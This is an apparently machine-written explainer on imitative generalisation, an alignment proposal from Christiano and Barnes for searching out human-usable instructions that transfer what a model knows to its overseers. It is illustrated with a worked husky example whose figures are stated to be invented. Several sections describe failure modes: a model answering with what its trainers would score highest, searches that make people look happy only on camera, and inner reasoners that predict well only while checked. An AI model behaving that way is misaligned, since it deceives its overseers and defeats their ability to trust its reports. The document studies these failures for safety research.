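# Imitative generalisation with amplification as a search for instructions to human overseers

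## Why overseers need to know what the model knows

Imitative generalisation is a research proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It deals with models that have learned from far more data than any person could study. A computer searches for a body of instructions (facts, rules of thumb, explanations) that people find plausible and that lets them predict well on that data. People then use the instructions to answer new questions, and a final model learns to imitate their answers. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2020, while at OpenAI, and his colleague Beth Barnes restated it under its present name in 2021. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano compared the instructions to a big reference manual that a person takes on trust and uses for whatever task is at hand.

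The need for such a manual comes from how people train models. Training requires a signal that measures how well the model is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a post by Christiano and Dario Amodei, sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute the score in a game of Go. For most real tasks, a person has to demonstrate the work or judge the model's attempts. The people who judge these attempts are the model's overseers, and they can reward only work they are able to judge. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a big computer network, are given in the post as too large for a person to demonstrate or judge.

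A model "knows" something, in the sense used here, when its predictions draw on that information, whether or not it can put the information into words. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) warns that if a model knows more than its overseers, it can suggest plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they cannot foresee. Overseers can train the model to answer questions about what it knows, but only questions whose answers they can check. These include questions where people can recognise a good answer without being able to produce one, questions where they can recognise a good explanation, and questions that an experiment would settle. Barnes thought such questions were unlikely to cover everything a model might learn from unsupervised training, meaning training on unlabelled data.

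### Inaccessible information

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) calls information outside that class "inaccessible". His example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Anyone can test the prediction by waiting for her to speak. The model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts to predict her well, but nobody can test an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", and the model has no ready way to give one.

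Christiano informally defines information as accessible if people can check it themselves, even if only once during training, with the help of other accessible information, or if it comes by transfer. Transfer happens when the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets this one right. For example, a model that correctly forecasts the next day might also correctly forecast the next month. All other information is inaccessible. The numbers on a bank statement are accessible, but the amount of money the customer really has may not be. Similarly, people can check what appears on a computer screen, but whether an intruder controls the machine may be inaccessible. Christiano considered transfer unreliable. Overseers also cannot tell whether an answer that came by transfer is right unless they have some independent reason to trust it.

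*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with a world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newtonian mechanics. People there observe the planets for a few hundred days and train a network on the observations. The network gives accurate forecasts for many days ahead, but the people still don't know the mechanics. Christiano worried less about scientific theories, because they are usually short enough to state, and more about knowledge that resembles intuition, such as an experienced programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain. The programmer can say little in defence of that judgement except that similar judgements have mostly turned out right.

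### Two ways to answer an unchecked question

Suppose the trainers of the Alice model now want it to answer "Is Alice happy?" They cannot check the answer, so they reward the model for being correct where they can check and for being plausible and consistent where they cannot. Two quite different policies would do well. The model could translate its internal picture of Alice's psychology into words, or it could give whichever answer the trainers would score highest, which Christiano called the instrumental policy.

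Christiano argued that predicting the score may be easier to learn than translating the model's internal concepts into human ones. The trainers compute the score, so a model that predicts people well can predict it too. Predicting the score takes few words to describe and reuses machinery that the model already has, whereas translation also needs a way to get from one set of concepts to the other. If training tends to settle on the simpler of two policies that score alike, it will tend to settle on predicting the score.

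The trainers also cannot rely on scores to distinguish translation from the instrumental policy of saying what they want to hear. A weak model following the instrumental policy would score poorly because it would guess badly at what they want. Christiano thought that once a model is about as capable as a person, the instrumental policy should score at least as well as translation, since it gives the true answer to checkable questions. It scores better where the truth looks slightly wrong to people. Adding more consistency checks changes little, because a model that can predict the score can also predict the effect of the checks.

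In the AXRP interview, Christiano described the same failure with a model that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. The model can talk about cats because it can predict what people say about them. But when asked "Is there a cat?", it may be answering "Would a person say that there is a cat?" The difference does no harm until someone uses the answers to choose actions. A search for actions that make people happy could then select ones that make people look happy on camera while something else happens off camera.

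However, Christiano noted that the instrumental policy, though it may be short to describe, takes more computation than plain reporting, because it must compute what is true and then which answer to give. A training method that favoured less computation might therefore favour plain reporting. He doubted that this would be enough alone, because a preference for simple models is useful and giving it up would reduce performance. The whole argument is informal, as he said, and he reported no measurements. The instrumental policy would also lose most of its advantage if large networks come to represent the world in concepts close to human ones, because the translation would then be short.

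Overseers could in principle do without inaccessible information and judge plans only by results they can check. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and end up in trouble with regulators, because the tests don't measure these losses. He expected people who relied on such measures to lose out to AI systems that used everything they knew. He therefore asked that a safe method also be competitive, which means performing about as well as ordinary training on the same data, at about the same cost. He thought an asymmetry also worked against people. A system needs access to one particular, hard-to-measure quantity to pursue human flourishing, but it becomes dangerous if any long-term goal that rewards gathering influence is accessible.

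### The wrong prior

Christiano's second argument concerns how a network chooses among explanations that fit its data equally well. A prior is the weight a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. For example, most people would expect "husky" to be the name of an animal and not of the ground it stands on. *notes on learning the prior*, a later commentary, describes the prior as what a model "expects to see". The likelihood is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true. The hypothesis "huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs" gives a high probability to the label "husky" on a photograph of such a dog. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, the weight of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

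In Barnes's husky example, every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky" therefore fit the labels equally well, so we can't use likelihood to choose between them. A network may well accept the second description, though a person would immediately dismiss it.

Whether this matters depends on where people use the model. In same-distribution training, also called iid training (for "independent and identically distributed"), the questions used in training and those the model later answers are drawn independently from the same pool. For example, people label a thousand photographs picked at random from a million, and the model labels the rest. If some of the million show huskies on grass, the sample will probably include a few, and training on them will correct the mistake.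 Distribution shift is a difference between the questions a model trains on and those it later answers, as when the training huskies all stand on snow and the new ones on grass. The training data then cannot correct the mistake, and the prior determines the answer. The same problem arises when a model trains on questions that overseers can check and then answers questions that they cannot. These questions come from a different pool, so the network's prior determines the answers.

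Theorists are still working out when such a step is safe. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard learning-theory framework from the number of examples a learner needs to the number of requirements it must observe before it performs well on a wider family of them. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. The guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the observed requirements with the unobserved ones, but whether checked and unchecked questions are connected in this way is in doubt.

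Every learning algorithm has such a leaning, as the Alignment Newsletter noted in its summary of Christiano's argument. In a network, it depends on technical details such as which solutions the training algorithm finds most easily. In his 2020 essay "Better priors as a safety problem", Christiano claimed that the resulting prior is wrong, and that this is a safety problem as well as a waste of data. He conceded that the safety problem is not obvious, because if networks are what works, safe and unsafe systems will both use them and have the same bad prior.

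Christiano's argument uses an idealised case, the universal prior. A prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is some constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all data x. Given enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions. With limited data the constant matters, and a good hypothesis may be reached indirectly. Christiano imagined a clumsy programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it may be to write a small interpreter for a better language, then write the program in that language. Similarly, he suggested, the best predictor available to a learning process with a poor prior may be a program that itself reasons with a better prior. Such a program can rule out most random hypotheses before seeing any data, for example all those that fail to explain why it exists.

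He saw two dangers in this. A program that aims to predict well may generalise badly to questions whose answers nobody can check, which would put safe systems at a disadvantage against systems with simpler goals. Or the program may have a goal unrelated to prediction, since many goals would give it reason to predict well only while people are checking. His preferred remedy was to give the outer system a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do better, and he hoped to get that prior from human judgement.

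The argument is strongest for the idealised case. Christiano thought it also applied to real networks, but he said it was unclear how serious either danger was in practice. Methods that people need anyway against models with unwanted goals might also deal with the second danger. Later evidence supports only the weaker premise that networks and people organise what they see differently. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, reported that vision models do not always "see" as people do and that reorganising their visual representations can make them more robust and reliable. This is a reason to want more human-like priors in image models, but it is not evidence that networks contain reasoners with goals of their own.

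### What amplification leaves out

Researchers already had two methods for supervising work that a person could not judge unaided. Amplification helps a person answer a hard question by having AI assistants answer parts of it, then trains a model on the result and repeats the process with harder questions. In OpenAI's example, a person splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. For example, one model might argue to a network administrator that a line in a log file shows a break-in, and the other that it is harmless.

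When OpenAI announced amplification in 2018, there was little evidence for it. The researchers had tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm in place of the human overseer. On all five, the model never saw the correct answers but did about as well as a model trained directly on them.

Problems of this kind suit the method because their solutions follow from small steps of reasoning. Other questions can't be broken into simpler ones. Christiano's example in the AXRP interview was the height of the Eiffel Tower, which somebody has to go and look at to find out. A network learns many such facts in training. Amplification breaks a task into pieces that the trained model can also perform, and the work of learning doesn't break up that way. A large enough team could in principle read all the training data and draw its own conclusions,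 but a model that knows the height of the tower may not know how to find an article and learn the height from it.

An assistant with a search engine could supply a single fact. Christiano's harder example is an image classifier that has learned that a particular kind of curve often belongs to a book. The evidence for this is a correlation across the whole dataset, so an overseer who wants to confirm it has to send the assistants through the dataset, then send them again for the next question of the kind. Debate has the same problem, because a model that appeals to the pattern can prove it only by bringing the dataset into the argument. The overseer can check the pattern every time or refuse the answer, which makes the system less capable, or accept the answer unchecked, which makes it less safe. Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a full solution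 on its own, largely because some of the model's knowledge would never come out through either.

Imitative generalisation would go through the whole dataset once, during the search for instructions. The instructions would record what the search finds in a form that overseers and their assistants can use on any later question.

### Origin and status

"Inaccessible Information", which Christiano published on 3 June 2020, ends with a list of possible responses but no obvious way forward. In July he published "Learning the prior", which first set out the proposal. He thought the proposal might resolve what he saw as one of the largest conceptual obstacles left for amplification and debate, and he said he was more optimistic than a month before. He also wrote that it might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons and that the post came nowhere near showing convincingly that it was feasible.

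Barnes published her restatement on 10 January 2021. It grew out of work with Christiano at OpenAI and explains a simplified version without amplification. She warned that it had enough serious open questions to be "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". That December, Christiano told AXRP that he thought most often about problems of this kind and that he doubted whether written text could hold everything a network learns. Commenters on the forums where alignment researchers publish were still linking to Barnes's post in June 2026.

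## The procedure from start to finish

The procedure starts from two sets of questions. The training questions, D, have known answers. They might be photographs of dogs, each with its breed recorded. The target questions, D′, come from a different pool and have no recorded answers. In the example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the people who label the photographs know what a dog is and what a breed is, but they cannot tell all the breeds apart and have no guidebook.

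If D were small, these people would not need instructions. They could study the labelled photographs, learn what each breed looks like and label D′ themselves. If D′ were too large for that, they could label a random sample and train a model to label the rest. Barnes conceded that people sorting dogs in real life would do something like this, or would use an existing guide. The instructions, z, become necessary when D is too large to study, or when the link between appearance and breed is too complicated to infer from a few examples. *Notes on learning the prior* describes the ideal z as a record of every lesson in D that a human could understand, in a form that people can apply to new questions.

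### Collecting judgements and training the imitators

People make two kinds of judgement. For the human prior, they read a candidate z and judge how plausible it is, without looking at D. For the human likelihood, they assume z is true, look at a question x from D and judge how plausible the answer y is. For example, a labeller might read a guidebook entry that describes huskies as fluffy and wolf-like, look at one photograph and estimate the chance that its label is "husky". Labellers consider one photograph at a time, so nobody has to keep the whole dataset in mind.

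Barnes explained on the AXRP podcast in April 2021 that, with unlimited people and time, they could judge every candidate z, judge every training example in the light of each candidate, and then keep the best candidate. But a search that tried 10,000 candidates on a million photographs would need ten billion judgements. Developers therefore collect a sample of human judgements and train two models to imitate them, one for the human prior and one for the human likelihood. The search then uses these models in place of human judges.

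The likelihood imitator must learn what a person given z would answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If developers trained it on the true labels, it could learn to recognise huskies directly from the photographs and ignore z. That would bring back the network's own prior, which the procedure is meant to replace. Because the imitator learns only from people's judgements, a fact about huskies can improve its predictions only if it is in z or people already know it.

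Both imitators work on the same distribution they were trained on, provided that developers can sample training examples from all the candidates and questions on which they will later use them. Barnes found the scheme easiest to analyse assuming that machine learning can imitate most human behaviour under those conditions. With weaker models, the final answers would depend on the models' limitations as well as on human judgement.

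### Why people compare pairs

Few people could say whether a page of instructions has a probability of one in a million or one in a hundred million. Barnes thought it unreasonable to ask them for such numbers. She proposed instead asking which of two candidate sets of instructions is more plausible, or which of two answers is more plausible given the instructions. Researchers had already used such comparisons to train language models on human preferences.

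A model can turn the comparisons into scores. In the usual method, it gives each item a score s and fits the scores so that the probability of a person choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

For example, if people choose A three times out of four, its score is higher than B's by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Only differences in score matter for the human prior, because adding the same constant to every candidate's score does not change which candidate comes first. Differences are also enough for the human likelihood, because the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question add up to one, so the differences between the answers' scores determine the probabilities.

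Comparisons are less informative when the gap in plausibility is large. If everyone prefers one candidate to another, their choices show the order but not whether the preferred candidate is a thousand times more plausible or a billion times. Developers could estimate such a gap by comparing candidates that lie between the two. They would need a fairly good estimate, because the search weighs plausibility against fit to the data, and an error in the scale would change how much data it takes to outweigh people's doubts.

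### Finding z*

The search looks for the instructions with the highest total score:

z* = the z that maximises log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D. Here prior(z) is the human prior, and P(y | x, z) is the human likelihood of the recorded answer y. Logarithms turn a product of many small probabilities into a sum. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a score closer to zero is better. Instructions lose a little on every example where a person following them is unsure of the right answer, and they lose a lot where that person is confident and wrong.

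The candidates change as the search proceeds, perhaps from crude one-sentence rules to detailed guidebooks. An imitator trained only on people's responses to crude rules may misjudge a guidebook. The search makes such errors more harmful because it selects for high scores, and so tends to find candidates that the imitators overrate. Developers therefore keep collecting judgements on the current candidates and retraining the imitators on them. The imitators only need to be accurate for values of z close to the current candidates.

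In Christiano's full proposal, amplified overseers supply the judgements, so z can be longer than anyone could read. Barnes described a version with debate on AXRP, in which one debater can point to part of a long text and argue that it makes the whole text less plausible.

### Answering the target questions

When the search is over, developers draw a random sample of questions from D′, as *notes on learning the prior* explains, and people answer them using z*. Developers train the final model on those answers, and it then answers the rest of D′. In the dog example, a labeller looks at a photograph of a husky on grass and uses the finished guidebook to judge how likely it is that the dog is a husky.

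People therefore make the step from D to D′ by deciding what the guidebook implies about a dog on grass. The final model only has to imitate them on photographs from the same pool as those they labelled. Developers train it separately from the imitator used on D, or at least on fresh judgements, so that each model learns from examples of the questions it will face. Barnes expected that in practice the models would share weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. She also told AXRP that people can check any of the final model's answers by labelling the photograph themselves. They could not check a model trained on D in the ordinary way, because they cannot recognise the breeds without z*.

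### The husky example in numbers

Barnes gave no figures for her husky example, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the search has reached the two descriptions in her example. People give the description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog a prior of 0.01 and the rule about white pixels (the snow rule) a prior of 0.000001. In the 100 training images, all the huskies stand on snow and none of the other dogs do.

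Suppose also that a labeller following either description gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on every image. Both descriptions then have the same log-likelihood, 100 × log 0.95, or about −5.1. Adding the logarithm of the prior gives −9.7 for the fluffy dog description and −18.9 for the snow rule. The gap of 9.2 is the logarithm of 10,000, the ratio of the two priors, and more images will not change it as long as both descriptions fit equally well. The fluffy dog description therefore goes into the guidebook, and labellers who use it recognise huskies on grass.

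The result changes if the snow rule fits slightly better. This could easily happen, since labellers can see at a glance whether the ground is white but may hesitate over whether a dog looks like a wolf. Suppose the snow rule leads them to give the right label a probability of 0.99. It then gains log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041, on every image and overtakes the fluffy-dog rule at the 224th.

| Description (invented figures) | Prior | Probability of the right label | Score after 100 images | Score after 224 images |
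|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | 0.01 | 0.95 | −9.73 | −16.09 |
| White pixels, equal fit | 0.000001 | 0.95 | −18.94 | −25.31 |
| White pixels, better fit | 0.000001 | 0.99 | −14.82 | −16.07 |

The score includes the human prior once and the fit to the data once for each example. A large enough dataset can therefore outweigh any fixed degree of human doubt, even when one rule fits only slightly better. Making the snow rule ten times less plausible would delay the change by only about 56 images. Imitative generalisation is meant for far larger datasets, so the human prior can be relied on to decide between rules that fit equally or almost equally well, but not to keep a rule that fits consistently better from being chosen.

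Exceptions in the data have a much larger effect. Suppose one training photograph shows a husky on grass, and a labeller following the snow rule gives "husky" a probability of 0.01. That photograph cancels the snow rule's advantage on about 110 others. The example depends on D containing almost no such photographs.

The search may also find a better description than either of these, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and whoever collected these photographs took all the huskies on snow". This makes more claims than the plain description, so people should find it less plausible, but they may still prefer it to the snow rule. If its prior is 0.00001 and it fits as well as the snow rule, at 0.99, it scores higher than the snow rule at every size of dataset and overtakes the plain description after 168 images. Labellers who know that D′ comes from another collection can ignore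 the remark about snow. A regularity in D need not mislead anyone if z includes an explanation of where it came from, but the search has to find that explanation.

Vague instructions score badly even when they are plausible. Almost everyone would accept "a husky is some breed of dog", but if the dataset has 100 breeds, a labeller given only this instruction assigns the right label a probability of about 0.01. Over 100 images, the score is about −460.

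### The match with Bayesian updating

The objective follows from Bayes' rule, as *notes on learning the prior* shows. Imagine a person who could study all of D. Their confidence in z afterwards, called the posterior, would be

P(z | D) = prior(z) × P(D | z) / P(D).

If the examples are independent given z, P(D | z) is the product of the probabilities P(y | x, z). By Bayes' rule, log P(z | D) is then the sum of the objective's two terms minus log P(D). Since log P(D) is the same for every z, it does not affect which z scores highest. The search therefore finds the instructions that the person would have thought most probable after studying all the data, without requiring anyone to do so.

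This depends on the judgements being those of a consistent reasoner, the imitators reproducing them accurately, and the search finding the best candidate. The independence assumption can also fail. If D contains ten nearly identical photographs of the same dog, the formula treats them as ten pieces of evidence when they are worth little more than one. In the husky example, duplicates would help the snow rule outweigh the human prior sooner than it should.

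### One hypothesis or a range of beliefs

Choosing the single most probable hypothesis is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. A full Bayesian reasoner would keep every hypothesis and weight each one's predictions by its posterior probability. Proponents and commentators have disagreed about which of these imitative generalisation is supposed to do.

Barnes told AXRP that the aim is to find the best distribution over hypotheses, and that the result "isn't intended to be like a MAP". Christiano likewise wanted z to represent a full posterior. *notes on learning the prior* finds this ambiguous, because Christiano also described z* as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on past data, which sounds like a single best hypothesis. Its author could not see how the procedure as written would produce anything other than a MAP estimate, and adopted that reading.

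In the invented husky example, suppose the fluffy-dog description leads a labeller to give "husky" a probability of 0.95 for a husky on grass, and the snow rule leads to 0.01. After 223 training images, a MAP search chooses the fluffy-dog description and labellers answer 0.95, but after one more image it chooses the snow rule and they answer 0.01. The two hypotheses are almost equally probable at that point, so a reasoner who averaged over them would move only from about 0.48 to 0.47. Averaging makes little difference when one hypothesis is much more probable than the other. It matters most when hypotheses that fit D about equally well disagree about D′, which is the usual situation under distribution shift.

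The instructions, z, can express uncertainty by including several hypotheses with a weight for each. For example, they could include a note that "husky" probably refers to a wolf-like dog but may refer to the snow. The search would still choose a single text, but z would be a state of belief rather than a claim, so it would be wrong to ask how probable it is that z is true.

Christiano's answer was to replace the prior term with a measure of how far those beliefs depart from what people believed before seeing the data. Let q(h) be the weight that z gives to hypothesis h, and p(h) the weight people gave it beforehand. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

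KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)],

which is zero when the two sets of weights agree and grows as they move apart. The search then maximises the average fit of the hypotheses to D, weighted by q, minus this divergence. If z puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence equals −log p(h) and the original objective comes back. If z may spread its weight freely, the best choice of q is exactly the Bayesian posterior. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* also treats z as a distribution over hypotheses when it sets out the correspondence with Bayesian updating.

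The match is exact only if the search averages the logarithms of each label's probabilities under the different hypotheses. A person with an uncertain z would more naturally average the probabilities themselves and report one number. For a husky on grass, with equal weight on the two descriptions, that number is 0.48 and its logarithm is −0.73, whereas the average of the two logarithms is −2.33. Developers who want a true posterior would therefore have to ask people about each hypothesis separately or correct for the difference.

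### Recorded labels or a source model's outputs

Barnes's objective scores z against the recorded labels in D, so the search does not need a source model. A network trained on D in the ordinary way is used only for comparison.

Because the proposal is meant to give overseers what a model knows, developers could instead score z by how well people given z predict the outputs of an existing source model. The formula stays the same, except that y is now the source model's answer to x.

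Three surveys of alignment proposals touch on this idea without setting out such an objective. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky lists ways an imaginary AI company could reward its systems accurately. One is to transfer as much as possible of what a system "knows" to its supervisors, so that they can judge its work. His examples are imitative generalisation and Microscope AI, in which people study the inside of a trained network and use what they learn in place of the network. He does not specify whether the instructions should fit recorded labels or the system's outputs. Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices* (2022), a companion to her essay on how AI might take over, does not name the proposal but describes a similar goal. She suggests that removing a model's opportunities to cheat might require people to understand everything new it learns at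 about the same time as it does. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) mentions imitative generalisation only in a later note, among proposals that came out after the survey.

Fitting z to a source model would remove the shortage of labelled questions. The model can answer any question put to it, so developers could ask about photographs nobody has labelled, including rare breeds and unusual backgrounds. They could also record how confident it is, since an output of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.3 for "malamute" contains more information than the word "husky" alone. If the source model has learned from data besides D, its outputs may reflect knowledge that the recorded labels do not.

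The instructions would also inherit the source model's errors. Suppose the source model learned to recognise huskies by the snow, so it answers "not a husky" when developers ask about huskies on grass. With the invented figures from before, a labeller following the fluffy-dog description gives that answer a probability of only 0.05. If a labeller following the snow rule gives it 0.95, and the two descriptions fit equally well everywhere else, four such photographs are enough to outweigh the 10,000-to-1 advantage that the human prior gave to the fluffy dog. The snow rule wins because it correctly describes how the source model answers, even though it is wrong about huskies.

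That would help someone find the model's mistakes, but it would be a bad guide for labelling dogs. The problem is worse for questions that nobody can check. If the source model answers "Is Alice happy?" with whatever its trainers would score highest, instructions fitted to its answers will help people predict the trainers' scores rather than how Alice feels.

Recorded labels also contain errors. Barnes told AXRP that mistakes in training data favour a model that reasons about how the data was produced over one that honestly describes the world, because the first can reproduce the mistakes. The same applies to instructions, which score better if they predict a careless labeller's mistakes. But some labels, such as tomorrow's position of a planet, come from observation, so a source model's errors cannot affect them, and they are the better target where they exist.

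Scoring z against a source model's output also means that an instruction to copy that model fits the data perfectly. Barnes gives an instruction to copy a big neural network's output as an example of a bad z, because people who follow it get every answer that the network gets but are back to trusting the network on new questions. The human prior has to penalise such an instruction enough that instructions revealing some of the network's structure score higher overall, and the husky arithmetic shows how hard that is on a large dataset. Developers could forbid people to run the source model while they use z, but any z that contains an equivalent network would raise the same problem.

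### How this differs from a model that explains itself

Developers could instead train a model to predict and to explain each prediction. Such a model can predict well for one reason but give a different one in its explanation. If people reward explanations they find convincing, an explanation can earn the reward even if it is false or doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Cotra's *Appendices* raises an objection to requiring an imaginary model, Alex, to justify its actions. She expected the requirement to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or a demonstration can settle the matter with little effort. In policy, economics and much of biology, evaluators would have to rely on softer arguments that leave more room for interpretation, and they may also be wrong about what counts as a good argument. An explanation can therefore earn a high reward for suiting its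 audience. If the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, she suggested, its evaluators would have treated scripture and papal declarations as the final authority.

Imitative generalisation counts only the predictions people make with z, so an elegant account of huskies that does not help them label photographs gains nothing from D. Karnofsky draws a similar distinction between two ways an AI system could help build a better solar panel. It could issue detailed instructions and point out that its advice has worked before, or it could set out the engineering principles so that a team could design and explain the panel independently. The instructions in z must likewise set out principles that let people answer the questions in D themselves, except where they use a shortcut such as copying a network.

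Barnes applied the same standard to a version of the proposal in which z is a network with notes on what its parts detect. She told AXRP that the notes should be tested by whether people get the right answers with them. If a note calls something a detector of pointy ears when it really detects boats, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs and the score will fall. The test can miss other errors. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out that a note that calls a snow detector a husky detector does just as well on D, where all the huskies stand on snow. Only the human prior can penalise that note, for example because the supposed husky detector does not respond to ears, tail or coat.

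Cotra's objection therefore still applies to the human prior, since people may find false instructions plausible. How well people predict the answers in D can correct this. Suppose they give an appealing but false instruction a prior of 0.9 and a true but odd-looking one a prior of 0.000001. If the false instruction leads them to give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the true one leads them to give it 0.95, the true one scores higher after 22 questions. But if both lead to the same predictions on D and differ only on D′, the false instruction keeps its full advantage however large D becomes.

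## What form the instructions can take

In the husky example, z is a guidebook, but it can be any object if people can judge its plausibility and use it to make predictions. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* requires that z can hold everything a neural network could learn from D, that a computer can search for it, and that people can understand it. The weights of an ordinary network meet the first two requirements, since training routinely finds them, but nobody can read them. A page of plain English is easy to read but holds very little. The forms researchers have proposed for z lie between these extremes.

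### From a few pages to a library

Christiano's simplest version of the instructions, z, was a few pages of background material. *notes on learning the prior* quotes his forecasting example, in which the pages contain some explicit models for extending trends, a few important assumptions and estimates of many quantities. A person can read all of it, judge it as a whole and apply it to one question at a time.

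A few pages of instructions suit data that has a short explanation. If D recorded the movements of the planets, the laws of motion and gravitation would fit on one page and predict almost everything in it. Most of what a network learns from photographs or conversations can't be summarised this way. Christiano conceded that forecasts made from a few pages would be worse than those of a person who had practised on D for years. Training a network directly on D is comparable to that practice, so short instructions would not be competitive on most tasks.

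He therefore suggested a z as large as a library, with books of facts and rules of thumb about the world. *notes on learning the prior* compares this to letting people spend a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. A model that imitated their answers would contain more knowledge than any person has, but its answers would still rest on human judgement. The notes acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, because it is hard to see how a model without Wikipedia could learn to imitate people who have it.

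A library is too long for one person to read, so amplified overseers would have to find the relevant passages. Finding a good library is also hard, because a computer cannot improve a text by small numerical steps as it improves a network's weights. Barnes thought the biggest problem was that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words with reasonable effort. It is probably much harder to explain in writing how to recognise a breed of dog than to show someone a few examples. A labeller who checks a photograph for listed features may also do worse than one who relies on unconscious pattern recognition.

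A guidebook to dog breeds could help a labeller by including a diagram of each breed's main characteristics, and the labeller could rely on their own eyesight for the rest. But Barnes pointed out that people are unusually good at vision, and that it is much less clear how to help them follow instructions about how proteins fold. Even for images, a text containing all the information in a vision model would be extremely long.

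### Text that a model produces on request

A text too long to write down can still be usable if a model can produce any part of it. Christiano imagined a z of trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 7,600 years to read a single trillion. In the simplest arrangement, a second model, M_z, takes a number i and returns the i-th word, so nobody ever stores the whole text.

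Christiano doubted that this would work for flat text, meaning one long string of words, because the model's task would be too hard. To produce the 600-billionth word, M_z would have to match the start of the sentence without having written it. He preferred to arrange z as a tree. The top of the tree is an object too complex for anyone to read, such as everything there is to know about dogs. M_z relates it to slightly simpler objects, perhaps sled dogs and hounds, and relates those to simpler ones in turn, until it reaches something a person can read, such as a paragraph on the husky's coat. M_z only has to unpack one level at a time. If each object unpacks into ten others, twelve steps can reach any of a trillion passages.

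Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described a similar object in notes from January 2021, which Evan Hubinger published in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*. Irving wrote that nobody believed a wall of text was the right type for z, and that Christiano had meant it only as a thought experiment. He wanted a generative network that produces statements when asked, each with a probability so that z can include uncertain claims. An overseer could also ask the network separately what its terms mean. For example, whether "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" is true depends on the meaning of "fluffy".

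Mistakes can enter at every step of the tree. If M_z unpacks each object correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about one in nine twelve-step paths contains a mistake. Overseers may also open some branches only when they reach the target questions, so D never tests what those branches contain. In reply to a similar worry, Christiano said that whatever judges the plausibility of z has a reason to open such branches during the search, to show that z is more complicated than it needs to be. This works only if the judging process is thorough enough to find them.

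### A network with written notes

Barnes's alternative was to leave most of the knowledge in a neural network and attach notes to its parts. One note might state that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron indicates whether the dog is a husky. Developers would search for the weights and the notes together. They would score each combination as before, with people using the annotated network to predict the answers in D.

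A labeller who assumes the notes are true can run the network on a new photograph and see which parts respond. If the parts marked "fluffy coat", "pointy ears" and "tail" all respond strongly, the photograph probably shows a husky. The same responses might help answer other questions, such as whether the dog's ears are visible.

An annotated network can leave low-level work unexplained. Barnes gave the example of a blind person who has to label photographs. With written instructions alone, this person would have to work through each image pixel by pixel, doing calculations to find edges and other simple shapes. With an annotated network, they could read off whether the image contains floppy ears or a fluffy coat. The text can be much shorter because the weights hold the rest of the information. The search can also begin from a network already trained on D, which will have learned to detect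 some features of dogs.

The notes can be wrong, however. A snow detector marked "husky detector" fits D as well as the same detector labelled correctly, so the search depends on the human prior to reject it. People judge the weights and the notes together, and they can trace which parts of the network feed into the supposed husky detector. If a high reading from a part marked "snow" is enough to activate it, and the parts marked "ears", "tail" and "coat" contribute nothing, the note conflicts with people's knowledge that snow doesn't determine a dog's breed. People should give this combination a low prior, and the search should then prefer a network whose husky detector uses the dog's features.

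The search could instead move the false note further down. If it relabels the snow detector "pale, fluffy coat", the connection to "husky" looks reasonable. To catch this, people have to look at the detector's inputs, which might include parts that respond to flat white areas at the bottom of the picture. They may have to repeat the check at each level until they reach features simple enough to test directly. Wherever they stop, the part below is a black box that they trust as they would any other network. For example, an ear detector trained on D might respond to something else in the photographs of D′. Barnes, too, left open what kind of weights and notes would let a person understand a computation well enough to use all the knowledge it contains or to judge how plausible it is.

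### From a separate text to the source model itself

About a year after proposing imitative generalisation, Christiano changed his mind about z. He had pictured z as something much bigger than a neural network, which would be condensed by another network. He came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the "unaligned" network produced by ordinary training on D, and he was less optimistic about a separate model that outputs everything the unaligned network has learned.

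The argument for this view is that z has to compete with a trained network's weights, which are already a compressed record of what the network learned from D. Instructions that hold the same knowledge need not be much larger, but if they must be just as accurate and take as little computation to find, they will probably look a lot like the weights. A person who spent one second on each weight of a network with eight billion weights, a modest number for a language model, would need about 250 years. Christiano set the difficulty of size aside for the time being and considered an overseer with plenty of time to study a z that large. He expected that if this case could be solved, extending the solution to people with limited time would be straightforward.

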